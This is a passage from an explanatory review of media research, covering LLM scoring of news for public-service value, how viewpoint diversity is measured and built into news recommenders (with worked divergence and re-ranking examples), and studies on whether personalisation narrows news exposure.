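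The paper's description of the data is also inconsistent. It says the scale runs from 1 to 5, but the most common diversity score was 0. It reports more than 4,000 ratings, but 30 editors scoring 30 articles on four criteria could produce at most 3,600. The 293 zeros for diversity made up 55% of the ratings on that criterion, which implies about 530 ratings for diversity and just over 2,000 in all.

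### How close the models came

Mel and Noir averaged the editors' scores for each article, took the five highest articles out of 30, and compared them with each model's top five. Their more detailed measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@5. It takes the editors' average score for each article the model chose and divides it by a number that grows further down the list:

DCG@5 = s₁/log₂2 + s₂/log₂3 + s₃/log₂4 + s₄/log₂5 + s₅/log₂6

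The s values are the editors' scores for the model's first to fifth choices. NDCG@5 is this total divided by the total for the best possible list, so a perfect list gets 1. If the editors' five highest-rated stories scored 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, the best possible total would be 9.56, and a model that swapped only the top two would still get 0.98.

Precision@5 ignores order. It is the number of articles that appear in both top fives, divided by five.

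| Model | NDCG@5 | Articles shared with the editors' top five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 0.95 | 4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.94 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.91 | 3 |
| Command R+ | 0.82 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 3 |
| WizardLM-2 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 2 |

Mel and Noir report a Precision@5 of 0.75 for the two best models, which is impossible with five articles. Their printed lists show four matches for each model, so the correct figure is 0.8.

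Random picks would match the editors on one article in six, or 0.17. The chance of matching at least four of the five by luck is below one in a thousand, so the top two models did detect something the editors valued, even allowing for their being the best of eight. Two matches are much weaker evidence, since random picks match at least two 18% of the time. A model can also get an NDCG well above zero without finding any of the editors' favourites. In the example above, choosing five other articles, each with an editors' average of 1.5, would give 0.46, so Mistral Large's 0.51 may be little better than guessing.

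Because the list is so short, a single article changes precision by 0.2, which makes the ranking too unreliable a basis for choosing a supplier. Mistral Nemo, a small, cheap model, finished far above the same company's Mistral Large. All eight models date from 2024 and newer ones are much more capable, so the poor scores are weak evidence of what a newsroom could achieve today.

The models also made similar mistakes. Six of the eight put article 28 in their top five, though the editors did not, and only WizardLM-2 included article 01, the editors' fifth choice. If models share a misreading of the guide, or of what makes a story valuable, a publisher can't correct it by averaging their ratings. But the editors may have rated the two articles almost equally, in which case the models' choice would be no worse than theirs.

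The study does not compare a single editor's top five with the panel's, which would answer the question directly. The panel's average smooths out personal quirks, so a model may agree with that average more closely than two editors agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of models rating emotional support, warns against treating such a result as proof that the model outperforms people. But if a typical editor's top five also shared three or four articles with the panel's, a model that did the same would be a reasonable substitute for an editor's first reading.

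### Why diversity is hard to score

A newsroom needs a public-service score mainly to find stories about people whom the news usually neglects, since it can easily find a long analysis by a well-known correspondent without one. Yet the editors agreed less on diversity than on depth or cross-border relevance, and the only quality they agreed on less was whether a story was forward-looking.

Part of the difficulty is that whether a community is under-reported depends on what other outlets have published, while details such as an expert's name or a second source appear in the article's text. Editors from different countries will know different things about that coverage. For example, a Finnish editor may have seen many stories about the Sami and a Portuguese editor almost none. A model given only the article has to rely on its training data to judge this. Translation may remove further clues,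 such as a dialect or a local name for a group.

Another problem is that the scoring guide rewards the number of categories a story covers more than how well it covers them. It awards separate points for ethnic or linguistic minorities, for age or disability, and for gender or sexuality. A superb report on Roma families, with testimony and a full account of their situation, would get three points out of five unless it also focused on another kind of group. Models generally gave lower diversity scores than editors did. Mel and Noir suspect that the models missed implicit signs of diversity, but a model that applied the guide literally would also give low scores.

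The low agreement may partly reflect the sample. ICC depends on how much the articles differ, and more than half of all diversity ratings were zero. If only a few of the 30 articles concerned neglected groups, the editors had little variation to agree on. A fairer test would include many more stories about these groups.

There is also no evidence on how well the models ranked diversity by itself, because the top-five lists combine all four criteria. Scores for in-depth analysis were higher and more spread out, so they probably had the most influence on the order. A model could do well in this test and still miss the stories the tool is meant to find. Even accurate scores for individual stories would not guarantee a diverse list, since the five highest-scoring stories might all be about the same group.

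The EBU's partners are nevertheless trying out the system. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* explains that every article in their shared news hub gets a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and that the site is testing the scores as a way to preselect stories from the thousands that arrive daily. Editors can check the reasons for a score and change it, and their changes help improve the system. This is a sensible safeguard against overrating, but it works less well when the model underrates a neglected story, because an editor may never open it.

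### What later studies add

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, asked five OpenAI models to rate possible leads for a reporter who covers AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers also rated 75 leads and agreed very little. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 between pairs. The models came within one point of the average human score for a lead 72% to 92% of the time, on a five-point scale, but they usually scored too high. Each model had a larger squared error than it would have had by giving every lead the overall human average.

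The system did worse in a one-week trial. The reporter checked 20 of its 274 leads, and the model's scores were within one point of the reporter's only 47% of the time, although their averages were almost equal (3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter). The model overrated vague descriptions of new technology and underrated practical effects. But it found three leads that the reporter rated highly and had not known about, and a day's run cost about 15 cents. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests what to read, but it would be a poor basis for ranking stories without an editor.

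Better instructions bring a model's judgments closer to those of human readers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), GPT-4 compared pairs of news articles and agreed with readers 53% of the time when giving one overall verdict, barely better than chance. When it judged six qualities separately, including importance and objectivity, agreement rose to 72%. This supports Mel and Noir's decision to give each criterion its own prompt.

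Newsrooms can also try to reduce human disagreement before they involve a model. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals write standards for judging AI answers about the news. Other experts then tested the standards, and the team revised them. Agreement on how to classify a cited source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The team then built an LLM judge, a language model that scores or checks text, and rewrote its instructions where its labels differed from the experts'. On new examples, the judge reached an F1 of 0.81 for source type. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and 1 is perfect.

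A companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found that judges calibrated in this way did much better than the same kind of model without the experts' input, and that better prompts alone didn't make up the difference. On neutrality, which is closer to an editorial judgement, agreement among experts was 0.72 and the judge reached an F1 of 0.86. Both papers come from Forum AI, which builds such judges and has an interest in showing that they work. They also test answers to questions, not the choice of stories. Still, the procedure would suit the Public Service Algorithm, whose editors had a briefing and a written guide but no rounds of revision to settle what "diversity" meant.

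Revision can't remove every disagreement. When experts disagree fundamentally, Goldfarb and colleagues refer the case to a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. This does little harm for a label such as "scholarly source", but when the label is diversity, the outvoted editor may be the one who knows the community in question. The model would then learn the majority's mistake as the correct answer.

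### Whose judgement should the model learn?

Some researchers use substitutes for editors' scores. *NewsHomepages* (2025) infers editors' priorities from where they place stories on the home page, which supplies far more examples than any panel could. But placement also reflects what editors expect people to click on, so a model trained on it would learn those expectations too. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) gives every article its outlet's quality rating because rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is impractical, though it acknowledges that article-level ratings would be preferable. Outlet ratings would not help the EBU's exchange choose among stories, because the broadcasters that supply them are all reputable.

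The Constructive Institute, a partner of YEP News, collected ratings of individual articles, and more than 3,000 of them were used to train its model for finding constructive journalism. YEP News reports that the model is around 88% accurate. How good that is depends on what share of the articles were constructive. If 12% were, a model that rejected every article would be just as accurate.

Members of the public could rate stories instead of editors. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people each day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, propose a version for news in Australia. A nationally representative sample would rate stories for personal and public interest, and a model would extend the ratings to unrated stories. Meese and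 Herbertson want to preserve differences between groups of citizens so that majority opinion doesn't override minority views, which panel averages and majority votes both do poorly. They had not yet run the survey, and their design uses only headlines, pictures, bylines and dates, from which people can judge whether a subject matters to them but not whether the reporter spoke to anyone affected by it.

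## How is viewpoint diversity measured and built into a news recommender?

Developers usually measure viewpoint diversity with intra-list distance. They calculate how much the texts of each pair of stories in a list differ, then average the results. By this measure, three columns that argue different sides of a library closure score lower than a football report, a cake recipe and a car review, because the columns share so many words.

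Intra-list distance can also fail to distinguish between recommenders. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, tested four neural recommenders on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of what a million MSN News readers saw and clicked in late 2019. All four had an intra-list distance between 0.98 and 0.99.

A better measure has to specify how the stories should differ, and people who build recommenders disagree about that. Vrijenhoek's doctoral dissertation, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026), reports interviews at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, in which staff thought aloud about how they would diversify recommendations. Although all three organisations have a public mission, their staff understood diversity in very different ways. Vrijenhoek concludes that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organisation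 should instead state what it means by diversity.

### What four models of democracy ask of a recommender

How a publisher should define diversity depends on what it thinks citizens need from the news. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) drew on democratic theory to describe several views of what they need.

In the liberal model, citizens need freedom and enough information to vote, but they have no duty to follow politics. A recommender may show a football fan only football, provided the list reflects the fan's own choices and the publisher reports crises elsewhere on its site. Popular views may get more prominence than unpopular ones. Even a filter bubble can be useful as an "expertise bubble", where people who know a subject well learn more about it. The liberal concerns are manipulation, pressure from advertisers or political parties, and the concentration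 of power in companies that hold the data. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that most current recommenders inadvertently follow this model. They do so only to the extent that clicks reflect what readers want, and Helberger warns that recommenders can misread such signals.

The participatory model expects citizens to take an active part in public life. Under this model, a recommender should fairly represent all significant interests in society and nudge a football fan, for example, towards news of a library vote. It should also suit the format to the reader, for instance by offering background to someone new to council politics. The tone may be emotional or even activist if that moves people to take part.

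In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by comparing them with other people's. The recommender should present conflicting views calmly, perhaps side by side. Personalisation helps because the system must track which arguments a reader has already seen to find new ones. For example, someone who has read a finance officer's case for closing a library would next see the librarian's reply.

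According to critical theories, ordinary public debate already favours the powerful. A critical recommender would give extra prominence to marginalised people, such as an asylum seeker who depends on the library's computers. Helberger discusses this model only briefly, but later researchers have given it equal standing with the other three.

Four models may still be too few. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that the debate relies on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores agonism. Agonists hold that political conflict is permanent, so the news should let opponents fight openly without coming to see each other as enemies. A recommender built on this view would show readers that conflict rather than try to calm it.

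### Five measures of normative diversity

Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned these models into five measures, and RADio later gave all five the same mathematical form. Each compares the recommended list with something else:

- Calibration compares it with the reader's own history, by topic or by how difficult the articles are to read. A low value means that the list stays close to the reader's habits.
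- Fragmentation compares two readers' lists. A high value means that they are seeing different news events, which makes this the measure closest to the idea of a filter bubble.
- Activation compares the emotional intensity of the list with that of all available stories.
- Representation compares the viewpoints in the list with those in the available stories.
- Alternative Voices considers who is speaking. It compares the shares of minority and majority voices in the list with their shares in the available stories.

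A high value always means a large difference, which may be good or bad. Vrijenhoek and colleagues set out what each model of democracy would want:

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration by difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
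| Representation | – | Each view as common as in the available stories | The same share for every view | Most space for the rarest views |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A dash means that the model sets no expectation. For Representation, the table gives the mix of views that each model wants.

### The formula, worked through

RADio measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the shares of each view in the available stories P and the shares in the list Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then:

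JS = ½ Σ P × log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all the views. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no view in common.

Suppose the available stories about the library split evenly between view A, for closure, and view B, against it. The recommender picks eight stories that take view A and two that take view B. P is then (0.5, 0.5), Q is (0.8, 0.2) and M is (0.65, 0.35). The first half of the formula gives 0.034 and the second 0.039, so the divergence is about 0.073 bits. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the square root, here 0.27, because it behaves like a true distance.

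So far the order of the list makes no difference, but readers are far more likely to see the first story than the tenth. RADio therefore gives each story a weight of 1 divided by its position. In a list of ten the weights add up to 2.93, so the top story alone accounts for 34% of the total. The same ten stories now get very different results:

| Positions of the two view B stories | Weighted share of view B | Divergence (bits) | Square root |
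|---|---|---|---|
| Order ignored | 20% | 0.073 | 0.27 |
| 9 and 10 | 7% | 0.177 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 6 | 23% | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 2 | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With both view B stories at the top, the list counts as almost perfectly balanced even though eight of its ten stories favour closure. This score is reasonable if readers rarely look past the second headline, but misleading if they read all ten stories. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose this steep discount because people open only a small fraction of the stories on a news site. A publisher could check its own logs and choose a gentler discount.

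A more serious limitation is that the formula measures how far a list differs from the available stories, but not in which direction. Suppose 10% of the voices in the available stories belong to minority groups. If we ignore the order of stories, a list that includes no minority voices has a divergence of 0.052 bits, while a list that doubles their share to 20% has only 0.014. Under the critical model, a high value on Alternative Voices is desirable, so an editor who went by the number alone would choose the list without any minority voices. It is safer to set the desired shares as the target and aim for a low divergence from them.

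The published results should also be read with caution. On MIND, random lists diverged about twice as much on Representation (0.26) as the neural recommenders' lists did (0.12 to 0.14). This is unexpected, because a random selection should resemble the available stories at least as closely as one chosen for clicks. Vrijenhoek and colleagues drew the random lists later in their software, which may explain some of the gap.

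### Re-ranking towards a target

The easiest way to add viewpoint diversity to a news recommender is to re-rank its output without changing the recommender itself. Suppose it returns six stories about a proposed library closure, and the final list has room for four. Four of the stories argue for closure, with relevance scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and two argue against it, with scores of 0.60 and 0.40. Sorting by score alone would fill the list with stories that support closure.

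A greedy re-ranker fills one place at a time. It takes each remaining story's relevance score and subtracts a penalty, which is the divergence from the target that the list would then have, multiplied by a chosen weight. With a target of half and half, a weight of 1 and no discount for position, it works like this:

1. Any first story makes the list one-sided, so the penalties are equal and the story with 0.90 wins.
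2. A second story for closure would keep the list one-sided, at a penalty of 0.31, so the best of them drops from 0.85 to 0.54. The story against closure with 0.60 has no penalty and wins.
3. A story from either side would now tilt the list equally, so the one with 0.85 wins.
4. A third story for closure has a penalty of 0.05 and ends up at 0.75. The last story against closure has no penalty but only 0.40, so it loses.

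The result is three to one, although the editors asked for half and half. With a weight of 10, the penalty in the last step would be 0.49 and the story against closure would have the higher score, 0.40 to 0.31. The weight determines how much relevance the recommender gives up for balance, so editors should choose it along with the target.

### D-RDW: a random walk with a quota

Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, built a recommender around an editorial target. The name stands for Diversity-Driven Random Walks, and the method works as follows:

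1. The software draws a network that links each reader to the articles they clicked. It links an article nobody has read yet to the readers of the three most similar articles.
2. It takes random walks through the network from one reader to an article they clicked, on to another reader of that article, and then to something else this second reader clicked. Articles where many walks end are probably relevant.
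3. It removes what the reader has already seen.
4. From the remaining articles it selects 20 that together meet the editors' quotas, and among the possible selections it prefers the one with the most relevant articles.
5. If no selection meets the quotas, it can take longer walks to find more articles. Failing that, it makes a shorter list with the right proportions and fills the gaps at random.

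Li and colleagues tested this on more than 4,400 articles from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. They aimed to fill each list of 20 with three articles that mention only governing parties or their allies, three that mention only the opposition, three that mention both, three that mention independent or foreign parties, and eight that mention no party. They also set quotas for positive and negative sentiment.

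D-RDW and a greedy re-ranker applied to ordinary neural models both met these quotas exactly. D-RDW had lower fragmentation, at 0.39 against 0.58 to 0.62 for the re-ranked lists, so its readers had more news in common. Building its network took about 3 watt-seconds of energy, compared with 327 to 523 for training the neural models. An editor can also understand a quota of three opposition-only stories without knowing how the software works.

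The quotas required a very different mix of articles from the one the newspaper had published. Only 0.4% of the articles, or about 18, mentioned both government and opposition, but each reader's 20 stories had to include three of them. Party mentions are also a crude measure of viewpoint, because an article in which a minister attacks the opposition mentions both sides but may present only the minister's view.

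D-RDW and RADio both start from Helberger's deliberative model but reach opposite conclusions about tone. RADio associates deliberation with a neutral tone, and so with low Activation. Li and colleagues, who describe D-RDW as a deliberative recommender, wanted a diversity of emotions, so they reserved 40% of each list for strongly positive or negative articles, which made up only 12% of the available articles.

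### A2CG: diversity before ranking

A re-ranker can only rearrange the candidates it receives. If a hundred candidates include only two stories against closing the library, re-ranking cannot put four in the list. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (Hardy, Padó and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the first step, in which the system collects candidates, using a method called Aspect-Aware Candidate Generation (A2CG).

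A2CG describes each article by its content, category, sentiment, political leaning and frame, which is the angle the story emphasises. A library closure, for example, could be framed as an economic story about savings or a fairness story about people without computers. For each of these five aspects, the system replaces the article's vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so the article becomes a row of five codes. A small language model then uses the codes of the articles in a reader's history to predict the codes of the next one, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

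With a set probability, the system then alters this prediction by picking a set number of aspects at random and reversing them, which means multiplying their vectors by −1. It then searches for articles close to the altered prediction. Developers can change the probability and the number of aspects without retraining the model.

A2CG gives its users control, but not especially good results. Hardy and colleagues scored candidates from MIND by how well they matched each model of democracy, with 1 as a perfect match. A2CG's best scores were 0.62 for the participatory model and 0.56 for the deliberative one. Grouping articles into 50 clusters and taking one at random from each scored 0.76 and 0.87. Hardy and colleagues accept that simpler methods can score higher on a single model, but argue that A2CG is valuable because it is adjustable.

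A method that only retrieves articles similar to the reader's history got the best score on the critical model, 0.57. Hardy and colleagues suggest that averaging a history produces candidates generic enough to challenge dominant narratives. Another possible explanation is that the formula measures how much candidates differ from the supply but not in which direction, so candidates that neglect minority voices could also score well.

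The method may add little opposing opinion. For one type of reader, strong reversal raised the share of politically neutral articles from 15% to 49%, left-leaning articles from 2% to 5%, and right-leaning articles from 1% to 4%. This reader would get much more political news, but few articles that argue a case. Reversing a vector also may not lead to the opposite opinion, since the opposite of "left" in such a space may be "neutral" or something unrelated to politics.

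### What language models add, and what their mistakes do

All these methods need labels, and news archives seldom record which viewpoint an article takes. Vrijenhoek and colleagues used older language software to find names and match them to public databases. For Alternative Voices, they counted anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, which they call a large oversimplification. That rule would include an obscure company director but exclude a famous campaigner for Roma rights.

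Language models can classify articles by meaning. For A2CG, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B labelled political articles as left, centre, right or neutral, a task on which it had an F1 of 0.76 in earlier work. A smaller model that labelled frames had an F1 of 0.68. Hardy and colleagues argue that A2CG tolerates such errors because similar articles share a codebook entry, which reduces the effect of isolated mistakes. This may work for random errors, but if the model labelled all criticism of business as left-wing, the codebook would encode the mistake as a real pattern.

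Even random errors distort the measure. The library list has eight stories for closure and two against. If the model labels each story correctly 80% of the time, the labels will on average be split 68 to 32. The divergence from an even split then falls from 0.073 to 0.024 bits, so the list looks far more balanced than it is.

Labelling errors do more damage when a system selects stories by their labels and the target view is rare. Suppose only 10% of the available stories oppose closure. With the same 80% accuracy, 26% will be labelled "against", and fewer than a third of those will actually oppose closure. If a re-ranker fills half its list with stories labelled "against", only 17% of the list will oppose closure on average. Measured by the labels, the list meets its target exactly, so nobody will notice the shortfall unless an editor reads the stories.

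*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) shows how much less accurate frame labels can be on news unlike the model's training data. Its frame model, trained on American news, was right 67% of the time on similar articles but only 53% of the time on 300 Portuguese-language ones. It was especially weak on morality, fairness and quality of life. Yet it gave one of those three labels to 53% of the Danish articles and 40% of the Brazilian articles in the main experiment.

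Dattawad and colleagues used the labels to steer readers towards unfamiliar frames. At the strongest setting, Brazilian readers saw on average 1.8 frames that were new to them, but Danish readers saw only 0.2. The Danes' reading histories already covered about 12 of the 15 frames, while the Brazilians' covered fewer than four. Changing the frame also tended to change the subject, so a reader interested in housing might get a different topic instead of a different angle on housing.

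Newer models would probably label more accurately than those in these studies. A publisher should still have editors label a sample in its own language, check the error rate for each viewpoint separately, and repeat the check when the political debate changes.

### Why so little of this reaches readers

Most research on news recommenders takes a less ambitious approach to diversity. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) examined 314 papers from 2022 to 2024, of which 171 built and tested a recommender. Technical papers that address diversity mostly use intra-list distance. *Where are the Values?* (2024), a literature review, identified 40 values in research on news recommenders but found that researchers often evaluate their algorithms by accuracy and do not measure those values.

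van Drunen and Vrijenhoek attribute much of the gap to data. Publishers train recommenders on their own logs, but they borrow designs that academics have tested on public datasets. MIND appears in 57% of the papers that build recommenders. Only 30% of its articles are news, and the rest cover subjects such as sport and food. It has no labels for viewpoint and no full article texts, and by May 2025 its links to the articles no longer all worked. None of the four main public datasets covers an election. The longest runs for three months, too short to show whether a reader becomes more tolerant or better informed.

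Competitions reinforce the problem. The organisers of a 2024 contest that used Ekstra Bladet's data promised to address normative questions, but they chose the winner by how well each system predicted clicks, and the entries optimised only for click prediction.

Several better datasets are needed, because parties, minorities and public disputes differ between countries and change over time. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want European states to support these datasets, arguing that human rights law makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity. Existing EU data-access rules do not cover this purpose. The Digital Services Act, for example, gives researchers data for studying the risks of large platforms but probably not for building alternatives to them.

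Better data would not remove the obstacles inside news organisations. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and the technical team at a leading Dutch news platform. The organisation tended to prioritise technical features that served immediate business goals, which van Es and Nguyen attributed to practical reasons rather than ill intent or an unwillingness to consider other values. Some participants also misunderstood how recommenders work, which makes it harder for them to ask for something different.

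Vrijenhoek tried to address this at Ekstra Bladet by bringing technical, editorial and business staff together for four two-hour workshops. They discussed what the recommender was for and then designed measures by deciding what to count and what to compare it with. The workshops resembled those Enni and colleagues held with encyclopedia editors, and in both cases management could ignore the result.

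### Objections to diversity targets

Critics can fairly ask who has the authority to decide that 15% of a reader's list should mention the opposition and no other party. That number does not come from democratic theory, and Li and colleagues say their target is only one of many possible versions. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reply that the news organisation should decide, after a discussion that includes editors, developers and managers. They add that a recommender is not neutral just because it has no target. In Vrijenhoek's earlier experiments on MIND, one standard system favoured sport and another almost always put food and recipes in the top three, though nobody had chosen either result.

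Using the existing supply of stories as the target avoids inventing a number, but it makes the publisher's past coverage the standard. If a newspaper has neglected tenants for years, a recommendation list that mirrors its archive will neglect them too. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest outside comparisons, such as competitors' coverage or the parties' shares of political power. These are also open to dispute, so the publisher should make its target public.

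A second objection is that equal shares create false balance. If one party denies a well-established finding on climate change, a quota might give the denial as much space as the evidence. The usual defence is that the recommender chooses only among articles the newsroom has already checked and published. This defence works for a newspaper with strong editing but less well for an aggregator that takes articles from hundreds of outlets. A better solution is to limit equal shares to questions of value, such as whether a library is worth £180,000 a year, and apply the accuracy rules to questions of fact. None of the labels described above separates the two kinds of question, so for now editors would have to separate them.

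The third objection is paternalism. A reader who wants football news hasn't asked for civic education, and Helberger acknowledges that informing people can be hard to distinguish from manipulating them. Defenders answer that a recommender trained on clicks also steers people. This is true, but it doesn't justify steering them in secret. Helberger's liberal model suggests a way to respect both sides by letting readers see why they received a story and change the settings. A publisher could also keep a common front page for what everyone should know and base a separate personalised list on each reader's interests.

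Deliberative recommenders also need to know a reader's opinions to challenge them, so they have to infer political views from reading habits and store them. Helberger warns that such monitoring can discourage the free reading and thinking that the recommender is supposed to encourage. D-RDW avoids part of this problem by giving every reader the same political quotas, but it is not designed to find arguments that are new to a particular reader.

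## Does personalisation narrow the news that people see?

The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of the same name. Search engines and social networks had begun to rank results differently for each person, and Pariser feared that this would create "a unique universe of information for each of us", in which people would see more and more of what they already liked and the public would lose its common ground. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from 2022, defines an echo chamber as any media space that amplifies some messages and shields them from rebuttal. People can enter an echo chamber by choice, and the review uses "filter bubble" for one that ranking software creates around them without their choosing it.

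Pariser's argument holds only if personalisation changes what people see, the change leaves them with narrower news than they would otherwise have had, and narrower news changes what they believe. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, a recommender could fill a reader's page with football without affecting the reader's opinion of the council.

The software's influence is also hard to separate from the reader's own taste. Suppose a reader is twice as likely to click on a column for closing the library as on one against it. If the page shows equal numbers of each, the reader's clicks will favour closure by two to one. That imbalance is self-selection, and it would arise even if everybody saw the same page. Now suppose a recommender copies that ratio when it chooses the next day's columns. The reader's taste doubles the ratio again, so the clicks favour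 closure by four to one, and if the recommender copies that, by eight to one the day after. The recommender causes all of the imbalance beyond two to one, even though it only follows the reader's clicks.

Loops like this can arise in controlled settings. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title through simulations and experiments with hundreds of participants, in which the rankings changed as people used them. Real services also mix in popular stories, new stories and editors' picks, any of which can interrupt the loop.

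### Exposure on news sites and aggregators

Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, compared several ways of filling the recommendation box beside an article on the website of de Volkskrant, a Dutch broadsheet. They took 1,000 articles from one week in September 2016 and the recommendations the newspaper's editors had picked for them. They simulated which three articles various algorithms would have chosen from a pool of 21,973. Two of the algorithms used the reading histories of 500 people. For each recommendation, they calculated how much its topic differed from that of the article it accompanied.

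| How the box was filled | Average topic distance |
|---|---|
| What other readers of this article read | 90.0 |
| Editors' choice | 91.3 |
| Text similar to this article | 94.4 |
| Most popular articles | 95.6 |
| Text similar to the reader's history | 96.2 |
| Random choice | 114.6 |
| What people with similar histories read | 116.0 |

Neither personalised method offered a narrower range of topics than the editors did. Matching people with similar histories widened the range by about 0.4 standard deviations, making the selection as varied as a random one. The methods hardly differed in how closely their selections related to politics.

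The editors' choices were an easy standard to match, however, because they were picking stories to go beside an article, where a related story is the sensible choice. A front page would have been a harder comparison. The study also did not examine viewpoints, and no feedback loop could develop because no reader clicked on the simulated recommendations. Möller and colleagues warn that a system that learns from clicks will gradually drop rarely read subjects unless its designers protect them.

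Audits of Google News at about the same time also found little sign of filter bubbles. Personalisation based on a user's behaviour had small effects on the range of content, and the settings a user chose had no effect that supported Pariser's hypothesis. But the service over-represented certain outlets and under-represented others with large audiences. This skew is the same for everybody, so it isn't a filter bubble, but it can still reduce the range of news people see.

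Most people use several sources, so a single site can't show how narrow their news is overall. *How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news* (Scharkow, Mangold and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical model that separates differences between people from changes in the same person's behaviour, and found that these services increase exposure to news. The Reuters Institute review reports that search engines and social media generally lead to slightly more diverse news use, and found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. It puts the share of the British public in partisan online news echo chambers at 6% to 8%. In a seven-country survey from 2020, the United States was the only country where more than 10% of people relied entirely on partisan sources. Many more people in each country read no online news at all.

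These surveys measure the variety of people's news by the outlets they use. Someone who reads only the BBC counts as having a politically mixed source, whichever BBC stories a recommender shows them. The surveys are therefore good evidence that few people live in partisan echo chambers, but they would not detect narrowing within a large publisher's own site.

### Exposure on social feeds

Later studies had access to what people saw on social media, and their findings are less reassuring. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own side of politics, and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded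 sources.

People choose their friends and the pages they follow, so we can't tell from these shares how much the algorithm contributed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by switching a random group of consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first. On Facebook, those users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the usual algorithm had narrowed their feeds to some extent. But the chronological feed also contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

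The pattern on X, formerly Twitter, was different. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), several hundred American users ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. By the usual test for a filter bubble, it made Democrats' feeds slightly more politically mixed, although it also favoured activists from each user's own side.

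But the algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3%, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. For editors concerned with public service, this loss of news matters more than the small change in political mix, and measuring only ideological balance would not have revealed it.

### Do these changes affect what people believe?

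Guess and colleagues reported that a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram did not significantly change users' positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

Nyhan and colleagues tested the effect of like-minded content more directly. Around the 2020 US election, they lowered the rank of all content from like-minded sources in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users, which cut its share from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of the eight political outcomes they measured, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, changed measurably, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The academics had final say over the analysis, and Facebook's owner, Meta, could not block publication.

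Only about two-fifths of the feed space that the experiment freed went to sources from the other side, and the rest went to sources with no clear leaning. Users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues add that making a feed more one-sided may have a larger effect than making it less so, but they avoided testing this for ethical reasons.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four suggestions. In the balanced version, two suggestions agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed.

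Across three such experiments, the slant had almost no effect on opinions. The exceptions were two groups in one of the minimum wage experiments, which moved in a conservative direction by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues showed some participants increasingly extreme videos and others videos of constant extremity, and again found no substantial effect on attitudes. They also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become more extreme, and tended to be slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

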